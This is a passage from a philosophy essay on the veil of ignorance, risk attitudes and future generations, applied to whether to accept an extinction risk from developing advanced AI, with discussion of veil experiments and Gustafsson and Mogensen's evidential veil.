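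His result also depends heavily on the probability of the miserable future. If that probability were one in a billion instead of one in ten million, the miserable future would have about a twentieth of the happy future's weight, and someone with an exponent of 1.5 would favour survival. Nobody has good evidence for either figure. The argument is more useful as a warning about cautious decision rules than as advice, because a party can't tell which option is cautious until she has decided how likely the very worst futures are.

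Mogensen objects on different grounds, arguing that respect for other people's attitudes to risk does not support Pettigrew's method. Pettigrew adds up everyone's welfare in each future and then applies a risk function to the totals. The alternative is to apply the risk function to each person's own prospects first and then add up the results. Suppose two people can have 5 each, or can toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. The coin toss guarantees a total of 11 instead of 10, so Pettigrew's method favours it. But if both people have the risk function x², each values the toss at only ¼ × 11 = 2.75 and would rather have the 5. Mogensen argues that if we are cautious because we must not impose risks that people would refuse, we can't impose the coin toss on these two people.

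Pettigrew anticipated a similar complaint and answered that anyone who cares only about total welfare will sometimes overrule everyone, whichever decision rule she uses. That is true, but Mogensen replies that such a person has no obvious reason to defer to other people's attitudes to risk. A longtermist who cares only about outcomes can therefore resist the part of Pettigrew's argument that relies on respect for cautious people. This does not affect Pettigrew's argument about donors who are themselves cautious.

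For people alive now, the two methods agree about the gamble, because if AI either kills everyone or gives everyone S, it makes no difference whether we add up people's welfare before or after applying the risk function. They disagree about the long-run future, where Mogensen's preferred method fails. It needs each person's expected welfare, and he thinks that someone who might never exist has no welfare, not even zero, in the outcomes where she doesn't exist. One could instead work out people's prospects on the assumption that a particular population exists, and then apply the risk function again across the possible populations. But in an example Mogensen credits to Tim Williamson, adding one person with a life worth living to one of three equally likely outcomes, and changing nothing else, lowers the value of the option from 6.67 to 4.55.

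## What people choose behind a veil in experiments

Rawls, Harsanyi and Buchak used argument to work out what the parties would choose. Since the 1980s, researchers have also run experiments that approximate the original position, usually by having people choose a rule for dividing money before they know which share they will get.

### A high average with a guaranteed floor

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested two predictions they took from Rawls, that people behind a veil would agree unanimously on a principle and that they would agree on the difference principle. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report on 98 sessions with students in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. Three Polish researchers repeated the experiment in Warsaw.

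Five students at a time studied four principles, discussed them for about 25 minutes on average and then voted by secret ballot. The principle they agreed on picked out a distribution of yearly incomes. Each student drew a place in it at random and received a small payment in proportion. If they could not agree, the experimenters chose a distribution at random. These invented incomes, in thousands of dollars a year, show how the principles differ:

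| Society | Incomes of five classes | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 20, 30, 40, 56 | 4 | 30 |
| 2 | 12, 18, 24, 30, 41 | 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 | 15 | 17 |

A group that maximizes the lowest income, as the difference principle requires, gets society 3, while one that maximizes the average gets society 1. The students could also choose to maximize the average as long as nobody fell below a floor, and a floor of 10 gives society 2. Their remaining option was to maximize the average while limiting the gap between the richest and the poorest.

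Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, one chose to maximize the lowest income, ten chose to maximize the average, and about 78% chose to maximize the average with a floor on the lowest income. All 76 groups that could talk for as long as they liked reached unanimity. Seven groups in Warsaw, which had to vote after five minutes, did not. In North America the floors averaged between $10,300 and $11,300, slightly above the $10,000 that the researchers treated as the poverty line. In Warsaw they averaged $19,700. Students said in their discussions that they did not want anyone to starve but also wanted people to have a reason to work.

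This is close to average utility with a social minimum, a view that Rawls opposed in his later work. By 1995 he accepted a principle of this kind as one reasonable form of liberalism, though he still preferred his own. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher Richard Hare, who argued that Rawls's reasons for maximin were really reasons for insurance. People insure their houses because losing everything would be a calamity and the premium is small. Someone who followed maximin would keep buying more protection at any price.

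Frohlich and Oppenheimer count the results against Harsanyi as well as Rawls. But Harsanyi's party maximizes average utility, and the students could vote to maximize average income but not average utility. If a student's utility is the logarithm of income, the average utilities of the three societies are 3.10, 3.13 and 2.83, so a student who maximizes average utility also picks society 2. If the poorest class in society 1 earned 9 instead of 4, she would switch to society 1, but a group with a floor of 10 would not. The votes are not enough to tell whether the students were maximizing average utility or insisting on a floor.

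The payments were also small. In some sessions, people earned their income by correcting spelling mistakes, and each dollar of pay stood for a yearly salary of $8,320. A floor of $10,500 therefore guaranteed about $1.26 for a round of work. Under expected utility, a student has almost no reason to insure against losing a dollar, so most groups were probably thinking about the imagined incomes or about fairness rather than the cash. The researchers tried to make the stakes feel larger by lowering the lowest incomes and by giving people a $40 credit from which they could only lose money. They expected both changes to make people more concerned about the worst position, but only one group in the whole series chose to maximize the lowest income.

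The floor is hard to apply to the gamble on AI. Suppose it guarantees everyone ten more years of life in every possible outcome. Then neither choice meets it, because developing AI might kill everyone, and without AI some people have only a week to live. If the floor applies instead to each person's expected years of life, developing AI at a 10% risk of extinction easily meets it, since everyone can expect 1,260 years. The students never had to choose between these readings, because most of them were uncertain only about which income they would draw.

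### Choosing for others and choosing for oneself

Behind the veil, a choice about other people becomes a choice about what might happen to oneself. In 2016, Tatsuya Kameda and colleagues tested whether people connect these two kinds of choice. Participants divided money among three strangers and, separately, chose lotteries whose prizes they would keep. As Kappes, Kahane and Crockett explain in *From risk to fairness* (2016), most people used similar strategies for both. Those who gave the most to the worst-off stranger tended to avoid lotteries with the lowest possible payoffs, and those who maximized the total tended to choose lotteries with the highest expected payoff. According to *Economics of the community mechanism*, nobody had told participants to imagine a veil. Even those who did not follow maximin tended to take an interest in the lowest payoff.

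Kodani, Saito and colleagues (2021) repeated the two tasks and added a third behind an actual veil of ignorance. They again found that people who followed maximin when dividing money among others tended to follow it in their own gambles.

Kameda's participants were more likely to follow maximin for strangers than for themselves. Harsanyi's argument doesn't allow for this difference, because the person choosing behind his veil treats a place in society like any other prize in a lottery. The finding is closer to Buchak's Risk Principle, under which people should be more cautious with a stranger's prospects than they might be with their own. Kappes and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about how others will experience a loss makes people more careful. Most people might therefore want the developers of advanced AI to be more cautious than they would be if only their own lives were at risk.

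That caution depends on how much people must give up. In Kameda's task, a person could help the worst-off while reducing the total only slightly, and Kappes and colleagues doubt that people would still do so if it reduced the total by a lot. In the AI gamble, a person who follows maximin gives up 1,220 expected years of life (1,260 − 40), using Bostrom's figures and a 10% risk of extinction.

Later experiments without a veil also found that people care about the worst-off when deciding for others. In Ueshima and Kameda (2021), *Reducing variance or helping the poorest?*, participants dividing resources among others passed over the option with the largest total 73% of the time. The size of the smallest share influenced them more than how unequal the shares were. In Zoh and colleagues (2026), *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, volunteers allocated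 harm, measured in seconds, either to one person or to a group. Harming the group caused more harm overall but spared one person from taking a disproportionate share. The volunteers chose the group in 59% of trials, imposing an average of 68 seconds more harm in total. Someone strictly following maximin would have chosen the group every time.

### Saving more lives

Other psychologists had participants reason behind the veil before making a moral decision. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, ran seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. Some first decided what they would want in a moral dilemma if they did not know which of the affected people they were, and then judged the ordinary version. Others saw only the ordinary version.

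In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man into its path. Few people normally approve of pushing him, but more did after the veil exercise. In a task reported in Marketplace's *Want to be fair try ignorance* (2020), Americans chose between giving $200 to a charity that would cure two people in India of blindness and giving it to one that would cure a single American. People in the veil group, who were given a two in three chance of being one of the Indians and a one in three chance of being the American, were more likely to choose the Indian charity. Huang and colleagues found similar effects in a medical dilemma and in a question about self-driving cars. They conclude that impartial thinking explains the results, and that neither reasoning about probabilities nor general perspective taking would have been enough.

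In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that the findings support consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine whether an act is right. The choices match those that maximize expected utility when a person is equally likely to be anyone affected. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six people in the trolley case has a five-in-six chance of surviving if the man is pushed and a one-in-six chance if he is not.

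But these dilemmas cannot show whether people follow Harsanyi's rule or Rawls's. Somebody dies whether or not the man is pushed, so the worst outcomes are equal and a person who follows maximin is indifferent. If she breaks the tie by comparing the next worst position, she favours pushing, because five people then live instead of one. In the charity task somebody stays blind either way, and the same tie-breaker favours curing two people. A test of the two rules would need a case where saving more people makes the worst outcome worse.

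The results are better evidence that the veil can reduce self-interest. During the COVID-19 pandemic, *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, by Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, tested whether people would give a scarce ventilator to a younger or an older patient. In online samples of 414 and 1,276 people, participants who first imagined not knowing their age were more willing to save the younger patient. Older participants had opposed favouring the young, and the exercise reversed their view. Old and young people also have opposing interests in how long to delay advanced AI, so a similar exercise might reduce that disagreement. It would not make anyone's estimate of p more accurate, and nobody in the gamble knows p, unlike the participants who had been told their odds.

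### A principle for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies and analysed the answers of about 2,100 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees in fields of different quality, with help from an AI assistant. The other three members were computer programs, though most participants believed they were people. Participants chose a principle for the assistant, which could either collect as many trees as possible, by helping those in the good fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Only some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose. They were all promised a larger bonus, up to £1.50, for a larger harvest.

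In the largest study that used a written description of the game, the odds of choosing the principle of helping the disadvantaged were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. For example, if half of those who knew their field chose that principle, about 72% of those behind the veil would. In three of the other studies, the odds were between 2.2 and 9.3 times as high. The fifth replaced the descriptions with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no significant effect, even though participants still saw charts of who would get what. Because the preference weakens when the wording changes, it is a poor basis for deciding whether to risk extinction.

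Choosing to help the disadvantaged resembles choosing the difference principle, but participants had only two principles to choose from. Someone who wanted a high average with a guaranteed minimum couldn't choose that, and might well have chosen to help the worst-off instead. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such mixed principles.

The experiments also tested whether people would stand by their choices. After the game, each participant received a new random field and chose again. In the same large study, some participants had chosen to help the disadvantaged but would now gain by switching. In this group, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among veil participants who had chosen to maximize the harvest, only 29% kept that principle when they would gain by switching. Rawls would welcome these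 results as a sign that people can keep an agreement to help the worst-off, but the second round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping their principle.

Weidinger and colleagues think that fairness explains the choices more than caution does. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, on the statistical measure they used, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. The 51% may be too high, because participants explained their choices afterward, and those who had picked the principle about disadvantaged players could easily call it fair. If fairness did drive the choices, that limits what we can learn from them about the gamble, because a risk that everyone shares equally raises no question of fairness between people.

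### Students and Rawls's parties

Frohlich and Oppenheimer think experiments can help answer ethical questions because one philosopher cannot foresee what people with different lives would agree on. They recognised that their students still knew who they were, so the votes might have reflected the students' backgrounds instead of impartial reasoning. To check this, they compared Polish and North American groups that had worked under the same conditions. Nine of the 12 Polish groups and all 14 North American groups chose a floor, although the two populations differed in their aspirations and attitudes to risk.

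That is some evidence of impartiality, but the students are still not Rawls's parties. Rawls defined the parties by stipulation, so if students choose differently, he can reply that they reasoned under other conditions or reasoned badly. A unanimous vote for the difference principle would not have proved Rawls right either, just as the popularity of certain choices in Allais's lottery does not prove that the independence axiom is false. As Kappes and colleagues put it, "is" does not imply "ought". They add that Rawls wanted political arrangements that real people could support, and the evidence is relevant to that question.

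Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups agreed unanimously almost every time, which is surprising given that Kameda's participants divided into people who protected the worst-off and people who maximized the total. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups could talk, and they could compromise because an income floor can be set at any level. People deciding whether to accept a risk of extinction would find it harder to compromise, though they could delay advanced AI or spend more on safety.

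No laboratory could reproduce Rawls's third condition, that the rejected options have outcomes people could hardly accept. An ethics committee would not allow such an outcome, so participants who lose go home with less money. An experiment could still come closer to the AI gamble than these did. It could offer a whole group a choice between a smaller certain payment and a gamble in which everyone has the same chance of losing everything and experts disagree about the odds. This would at least separate caution about a shared risk from concern for the worst off.

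## Whether people who may never exist can be behind the veil

In these experiments, the researchers settled who would get the payoffs before anyone chose a principle. Harsanyi's formula also requires a fixed list of people, because it divides total utility by their number. The gamble on advanced AI has no such list. If AI kills everyone, nobody is born afterwards, and if it succeeds, the people born later will be different people from those who would have been born without it.

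Large decisions change who is born. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A technology that altered people's jobs, homes and lifespans would alter which couples met and when they had children. After a few generations, hardly anyone alive would have existed without it. Suppose people develop AI carelessly, and a woman born in 2150 has a hard life that is still worth living. She cannot complain that a more careful decision would have been better for her, because then she would never have been born. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this puzzle the non-identity problem.

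Three people, with invented lifespans, illustrate what this does to the veil:

| | Ann, alive now | Bea, born only if people forgo AI | Carl, born only if AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgo AI | 40 more years | 80 years | Never exists |
| Develop it, success | 1,400 more years | Never exists | 1,400 years |
| Develop it, everyone dies | 0 | Never exists | Never exists |

A party behind the veil normally asks how she would fare under each option, whoever she turns out to be. She can answer if she is Ann, but if she is Bea or Carl, she has no life to assess under at least one option.

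### Three candidates for the parties

Rawls considered whether the members of the original position should be people living at one time, everyone who ever lives, or all possible people. He chose people living at one time.

An assembly of everyone who ever lives sounds fairer because it would seat everyone the decision affects, but nobody can say who belongs to it until the parties have decided. In the example, its members are Ann and Bea if the parties forgo AI, Ann and Carl if they develop it successfully, and Ann alone if it kills everyone. If Bea attends and helps to choose AI, she will never have existed and so could not have attended. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, conclude that we cannot coherently imagine people choosing among options when some of the options would mean that some of the choosers never lived.

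Hubin (1976), in *Justice and Future Generations*, had noticed a narrower version of the paradox. Following David Hume, Rawls held that questions of justice arise only when resources are moderately scarce and people care about others only to a limited degree. One might therefore admit to the assembly only those generations that live in such conditions. But a distant generation's resources depend partly on how much earlier generations save, which depends on the principle the assembly adopts. So the assembly's membership could not be settled until its members had chosen a principle.

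An assembly of all possible people has a fixed membership, since Ann, Bea and Carl belong to it whatever it decides. One objection is that it gives a say to people who will never live under the principles, whereas a social contract is meant to be an agreement among the people it will govern. Brandstedt (2016), in *The Savings Problem in the Original Position*, also asks how such an assembly could accept any principle when every decision would leave some of its members without a life. The veil partly answers this second objection, because the parties would not know whether they were among the people left out, just as Rawls's parties do not know whether they will be among the poorest. But they can weigh that risk only if they can say how bad it would be never to exist.

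Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to compare living with never existing. Suppose that living is better for Carl than never existing. It seems to follow that never existing would have been worse for him, but then there would have been no Carl for whom anything could be worse. One reply is that Carl, once alive, can reasonably be glad that he was born. That is true, but it does not give a value for the two cells of the table in which he never exists. Writing 0 there, as for death, is a large assumption, because Ann loses 40 years if she dies today, while an unborn Carl is not around to lose anything. The assumption would also dominate the parties' reasoning. Any couple could have had an enormous number of different children, so nearly all possible people never live, and a party who saw this as a loss would worry about it far more than about her age or wealth.

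Limiting the parties to people who live at one time avoids both difficulties. They all exist before anyone decides, so each can compare her prospects under the options. Bostrom and Jones calculated their break-even risks from this point of view. But these parties have no reason to care what happens after them. In Rawls's version, they know that they are contemporaries but not which generation they belong to. Suppose a generation has 5 to spend if earlier people saved for it and 2 if they did not, and saving for later people costs it 1 either way. If its predecessors saved, it can have 5 by not saving or 4 by saving. If they did not, it can have 2 by not saving or 1 by saving. A self-interested party prefers not to save in either case, so not knowing which case is hers makes no difference.

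Brandstedt compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the others do, although they would all gain if everyone cooperated. The same problem applies to extinction risk. A generation that gives up a benefit to reduce that risk is also making a sacrifice for later people, and these parties would make it only for the sake of their own lives.

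### The rule one would want earlier generations to have followed

Rawls first tried to solve the problem by supposing that the parties represent family lines and care about at least their more immediate descendants. The philosopher Jane English rejected this solution in *Justice between generations* (1977). According to *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* (Picchio 2024), she objected that Rawls had assumed the duty to save when his theory was supposed to justify it.

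English and Rawls both came to prefer another answer, that the parties should choose the savings rule they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Their own generation must follow it too, so a party who would like to save nothing must accept that her ancestors left her nothing. Rawls credited Parfit and Thomas Nagel with suggesting this version, and acknowledged that English had reached it independently.

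Rawls calls the result a just savings principle. It sets a rate of saving for each level of development. The parties choose these rates by asking how much they would save at each level if every other generation followed the same schedule, comparing what they would put aside for their children and grandchildren with what they would feel entitled to claim from their parents and grandparents. Rates are low while people are poor and rise as saving becomes easier. Once a society has secure and just institutions, it need only maintain them and the wealth that supports them. Saving includes passing on knowledge and culture as well as factories and machines. Rawls does not think justice requires each generation to make the next richer without limit, and he suspects that great wealth can hinder a good society. On this account, a society with just institutions would not owe its successors the riches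 that AI might bring. But the schedule covers only how much to leave successors, on the assumption that there will be some.

Rawls does not use maximin to choose this schedule. Picchio gives an example of why, in which the numbers stand for each generation's income and wealth:

| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
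| Saving | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The worst position is 2 without saving and 1 with saving, so a party who follows maximin chooses not to save, and everyone stays poor forever. The difference principle also rules out saving, because later people cannot help the poorest early generation. Rawls therefore applies that principle only within a generation, after that generation has set aside its savings.

Rawls did not say which decision rule should replace maximin here. Picchio argues that two of the three conditions for maximin fail, since the parties could gain a great deal from saving and the burden on the first generation is tolerable. He proposes maximax, which chooses the option with the best possible outcome. Maximax selects saving, but it would favour a schedule that holds every earlier generation at 1 so that the last can be enormously rich, because a party might belong to the last generation.

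Picchio replies that the parties cannot consider this possibility. Rawls describes society as cooperation from one generation to the next, and people ordinarily have no way of knowing that theirs is the last. Picchio thinks Rawls's theory would need radical revision, and perhaps replacement, if everyone knew that a huge asteroid was approaching or that humans would soon become infertile. This is a reasonable defence of maximax as a rule for choosing how much to save. But anyone considering the gamble must consider that her generation may be the last, so on Picchio's reading Rawls's account of saving does not apply to the gamble.

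The condition about earlier generations is also a poor safeguard against extinction. Suppose people in 1900 had accepted a 90% chance of killing everyone in return for a technology that made their descendants rich. Anyone born later would be alive to look back only because the technology had worked, so she might well want her ancestors to have taken the risk. If it had failed, there would be no descendants to wish they had been more careful. Gustafsson and Mogensen raise the related worry that a woman who is glad to be alive might want earlier people to have followed whatever peculiar savings schedule led to her birth. It would be absurd to conclude that this made the schedule just.

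### Duties about later people that we owe to each other

One way to avoid putting future people behind the veil is to ask what living people owe one another concerning them. Hubin argues that people alive now have duties about future generations that they owe to their contemporaries. He compares these to a duty to interpret dead authors fairly. We may have such a duty, but he thinks we speak loosely when we say that we owe it to them.

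His parties care only about their own interests, as Rawls's originally did, but they know that parents in their society tend to treat their children's interests as partly their own. If a party accepts a savings rule and turns out to be childless, she has lost a little money, but if she rejects it and turns out to have children she loves, the extra money will hardly make up for leaving them a barren world. She therefore agrees that her society should treat the next generation's interests as if they belonged to people alive now, unless that would cause severe hardship. The argument doesn't need to assume that the parties care about their children, only that they know ordinary parents tend to.

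Hubin's argument covers only the next generation or two. He rejects extending it through our children's concern for their children, and theirs in turn. The parties, he says, protect the interests people actually have, and few people feel as attached to descendants they will never meet. He places concern for more distant people under a duty of beneficence, a general duty to promote human happiness, which he thinks usually gives way to duties of justice. Applied to extinction, his view gives the parties a strong reason to protect children who are already alive, and it may also give some weight to people's hopes for grandchildren. It gives the parties little reason to care whether humanity lasts another thousand years.

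Brandstedt rejects the condition about earlier generations, partly because it is much more specific than Rawls's other constraints and seems to have no purpose except to solve the savings problem. He would instead add what he calls the sustainability of values to the goods that Rawls assumes everyone wants, such as income and basic liberties. This is an assurance that people will be there to carry on what we value. He draws on Samuel Scheffler's conjecture that many of our activities would seem pointless if we knew that humanity would not continue after our deaths. Cancer research is one example, because its benefits may take decades to arrive. Others are building large public works and keeping up a tradition. A party behind the veil does not know which projects she has, so she wants the conditions that almost all projects need. Some people may care only about present pleasure, but she cannot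 assume that she is one of them.

Brandstedt's proposal gives living people a reason to avoid extinction beyond the fear of their own deaths, without including unborn people among the parties behind the veil. How much it changes the gamble depends on how much the parties value humanity's survival. Suppose a party values it as highly as an ordinary lifetime for herself, whether or not she lives for centuries. In the longevity version of the gamble, F rises from 40 to 80 and S from 1,400 to 1,440, so her break-even risk falls only from 97% to 94%. In the wealth version, F rises from 6 to 12 and S from 7 to 13, so her break-even risk falls from 14% to about 8%. Both calculations count people who would never be born only through what their existence means to people now alive.

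### A first generation that chooses to be the last

Suppose, then, that we keep Rawls's parties and the rule about earlier generations. Gustafsson and Mogensen argue that the parties can work out who they are, however thick the veil. In what they call Case One, the first generation faces a choice. It can save, bring a second generation into existence and leave it much better off, or it can save nothing and have no descendants. With invented numbers for the standard of living, the case looks like this:

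| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Save and have descendants | 3 | 10 |
| Save nothing and have no descendants | 4 | Never exists |

The parties know about this choice but do not know which generation they belong to. Each wants the highest standard of living for herself, and they reason as follows:

1. Nobody can make a choice that would bring it about that she herself never existed.
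2. The second generation will exist only if the parties choose a principle that requires the first to save.
3. The parties' own existence does not depend on what they choose, so they cannot belong to the second generation or any later one. They must be the first.
4. The first generation has 4 if it saves nothing and 3 if it saves.
5. They therefore choose the principle under which it saves nothing and leaves no descendants.

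The condition that English and Rawls proposed does not stop the parties, because there were no earlier generations whose actions they could wish had been different. Rawls also required that principles not refer to particular people. That might make matters worse, because the parties could choose the general principle that every generation should save nothing and have no children.

Gustafsson and Mogensen reject the objection that a choice that lets the parties identify themselves breaks the rules of the veil and so should not be offered. They reply that the veil hides facts that a person could use to favour herself over others. If the parties choose to have no descendants, nobody else ever exists, so everyone belongs to the first generation and this fact sets none of them apart. Nor can we keep such choices from the parties by not asking them about population, because decisions about saving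 and institutions predictably affect how many people are born.

The philosopher Daniel Attas has dismissed the idea of a first generation as more suited to mythology than to philosophy. Our ancestors became human gradually, and no sharp line marks where justice began to apply to them. But there can be a first generation without a sharp boundary, just as day begins without a sharp line between it and night. And a theory of justice should be able to deal with a first generation even if there never was one.

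The parties could instead be trustees who choose on behalf of others. Rawls sometimes wrote this way in his later work, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the parties as representatives of all the adult members of a society. Gustafsson and Mogensen object that a contract should be an agreement among the people it binds. They add that if a trustee can represent only someone who exists, and her choice does not determine whom she represents, she could make the same deduction and conclude that her client belongs to the first generation. If she could represent people who might never exist, she would have to decide whether existence was better for her client than non-existence, which is the same problem that arises for an assembly of possible people.

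The same reasoning applies to the gamble on AI, although ours is not the first generation. Bea will exist only if people forgo AI, and Carl only if they develop it and it succeeds. A party who believes her choice determines which of them exists can infer that she is neither. The veil still hides her age, wealth and health, but she knows she is not one of the later people, so she has no selfish reason to give them any weight.

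### Choosing a principle for the news it brings

The third step of the deduction works only if the parties think their agreement causally determines which principles govern society. Gustafsson and Mogensen call this the Causal View. They propose replacing it with an Evidential View, on which the parties think their agreement is evidence of which principles govern society but has no effect on those principles.

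The parties can care about a choice that has no effects only if they follow a suitable theory of rational choice. Evidential decision theory recommends the option you would be happiest to learn you will choose. Its main rival, causal decision theory, recommends the option you expect to cause the best results. Their recommendations differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a certain gene both gives people lung cancer and makes them want to smoke. Lighting a cigarette is then evidence that a person has the gene, but it does not make her any sicker. On the usual reading of the example, she should not smoke according to evidential decision theory, but according to causal decision theory she may as well smoke if she enjoys it.

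In Case One, the parties now think it false that the second generation depends on their choice, so they cannot use that claim to identify themselves. Their choice is still evidence about whether the second generation exists, and it is not evidence about whether they themselves exist. Gustafsson and Mogensen point out that inferring from this that the parties are not the second generation would be the masked man fallacy. I may know who my father is and not know who the masked man is, but the masked man could still be my father. Similarly, a party can be sure that she exists and unsure whether the second generation does, and still belong to it.

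She then compares what she would learn from each choice. If she chooses the principle of having no descendants, she learns that she is almost certainly in the first generation and has 4. If she chooses the principle of saving, she learns that a second generation probably exists and that she may be in it. If she thinks the generations are equally large, and so gives herself an even chance of being in either, she expects 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.5. Since this is more than 4, she chooses saving.

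The ordinary savings problem has a similar solution. Rawls has the parties assume that everyone will comply with the principles they choose, and Gustafsson and Mogensen extend this assumption to all generations, past and future. A party who chooses a principle that requires saving then learns that earlier people saved for her. Her choice doesn't cause them to save, but it gives her good news. Hubin pointed out in 1976 that a selfish party would have a reason to accept a savings principle if the parties assumed that their predecessors also complied. The Evidential View explains how such a party can care about whether earlier people saved, even though that is already settled.

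It also removes any reason to favor a peculiar savings schedule because it happened to lead to one's birth. The parties are already certain that they exist, so learning that their ancestors followed the schedule gives them no further evidence that they do. An assembly of everyone who ever lives also becomes coherent, because the parties' agreement does not determine who lives. In the earlier example, a party belongs to the group that actually exists, but she does not know whether that is Ann and Bea, Ann and Carl, or Ann alone. Her choice is evidence about which it is. She compares how good it would be to be someone in each group, so she never has to put a value on Carl's not existing or compare Bea's life with the life Bea would have had under another option. The non-identity problem still prevents Bea from claiming that a different decision would have been better for her, but the parties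 can compare the options without such claims.

### What the remedy costs

A party who holds the Evidential View and follows causal decision theory has no preference among principles, because she believes that her choice will change nothing. The remedy therefore requires evidential decision theory, but many philosophers think that rational people should care about what their choices cause, not about whether those choices are good news. A supporter of causal decision theory could still treat the parties as imaginary people who reason in an odd but useful way. She would then have to give up the claim that just principles are those that rational people would choose, and that claim was supposed to give the contract its authority.

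The Evidential View also departs from Rawls's picture of the contract. His parties refuse to agree to anything they could not honour, which makes most sense if they think their agreement will shape how they live. Gustafsson and Mogensen can answer that the original position is a thought experiment, and that we have to specify what powers its members believe they have. They also think that the condition proposed by English and Rawls looks ad hoc. A critic could say the same of the Evidential View, which has the parties doubt their own influence to avoid unwelcome conclusions. But the Evidential View is somewhat less open to this charge, because one assumption solves the savings problem, Case One and the difficulty about who can be behind the veil.

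The remedy does not help a party who follows maximin. Even with the Evidential View, she would prefer to have no descendants, because her worst possible outcome is then 4, whereas if she chooses saving it is the first generation's 3. Gustafsson and Mogensen note that evidential reasoning is compatible with Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. With the numbers above, a party who follows that rule chooses saving if the lowest chance she finds credible of being in the second generation is more than one in seven. If she finds every probability credible, the rule reduces to maximin. To avoid choosing extinction in Case One, a Rawlsian therefore has to let the parties use at least some information about how likely they are to belong to each generation.

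Those probabilities are harder to assign when chance decides whether later people exist, as it does in the gamble. Suppose a coin toss settles whether humanity ends with the present generation or continues for nine more of the same size. A party who does not know which generation she is in might regard every position she could occupy as equally likely. There is one position if humanity ends and ten if it continues, so she would assign a probability of 10/11 to humanity continuing. It seems wrong to be so confident about a coin toss merely because one result would lead to more people. She could instead keep the probability of humanity continuing at one half and divide it among the ten generations that would then exist.

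This puzzle is closely related to the Sleeping Beauty problem. A woman goes to sleep, and researchers wake her once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with a drug that makes her forget the first waking. When she wakes, she must say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Some answer one half and others one third. Gustafsson and Mogensen note that a person who follows evidential decision theory and answers one third can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose her money. They add that the argument does not carry over directly to generations, because it depends on the same person betting at each waking. They keep the coin's odds, for reasons to do with sequences of choices, and arrive at a form of average utilitarianism.

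## How the verdict changes with the people counted

A person behind the veil becomes an average utilitarian only if she knows that she will exist. The forum post *Reframing Average Utilitarianism* describes a choice between a world of a million people with an average utility of 10 and a world of 100 people with an average of 11. The chooser will become a random citizen of whichever world she picks, so she picks the smaller one for its higher average. Unless she wanted company, she would pick it even if it had only one citizen.

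Now suppose that she is one of a billion possible people, most of whom will never live, and that she values never living at 0. In the larger world she has a one in a thousand chance of living, so her expected utility is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. In the smaller world her chance is one in ten million and her expected utility is about 0.000001, so she picks the larger world. Her expected utility is the total utility of the people who live, divided by the number of possible people. That number is the same for every option, so she ranks options by total utility, as a total utilitarian does. Gustafsson and Mogensen list Kavka (*Rawls on average and total utility*, 1975) among the philosophers who have considered parties of this kind.

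She could give never living some other value, c. Each life then adds its welfare minus c to the total, so if c is 5, a life at 10 adds 5 and a life at 4 takes away 1. This view is called critical-level utilitarianism, with c as the critical level. A party who thinks no number fits cannot do the calculation. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2010) report that Melinda Roberts and Matthew Adler think existing can be better for a person than never existing, while Derek Parfit and John Broome worried that this leads to absurdity.

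### When chance decides how many people live

Gustafsson and Mogensen's parties know that they exist, but they still need a way to judge options when chance decides how many other people do. Suppose the first generation has 5 if it does not save. If it saves, it has 1, and a coin toss decides whether there will be a second generation, which would have 13. Gustafsson and Mogensen compare three ways to value saving:

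| Method | Value of saving | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average what each generation can expect if it exists | (1 + 13)/2 = 7 | Save |
| Treat every position a party might occupy as equally likely | (1 + 1 + 13)/3 = 5 | Either |
| Find the average in each outcome, then apply the coin's odds | ½ × 7 + ½ × 1 = 4 | Don't save |

The method of averaging what each generation can expect if it exists has a strange consequence. A life with a one in a million chance of happening counts as much as a life that is certain, so nobody gains anything by making good future lives more likely, as long as they are already possible. Gustafsson and Mogensen's main reason for rejecting it comes from a sequence of choices. The first generation can take a safe option or a bold one before a coin toss. If it takes the bold option and the coin lands tails, it can also create a second generation, which would raise its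 own welfare but live badly:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 | 2 |
| Bold, with no second generation | 11 | 3 |
| Bold, with a second generation after tails | 11 | First generation 7, second generation 1 |

After tails, a party who uses this method would create the second generation, because the average of 7 and 1 is 4, which is more than 3. She foresees this before the toss and calculates that the first generation can expect 9 from the bold option and the second, if it exists, can expect 1. The average is 5, so she takes the safe option, which is worth 6. But the bold option without a second generation would have been better for everyone, however the coin landed. A party who uses the outcome-by-outcome method values the bold option at ½ × 11 + ½ × 4 = 7.5 and takes it.

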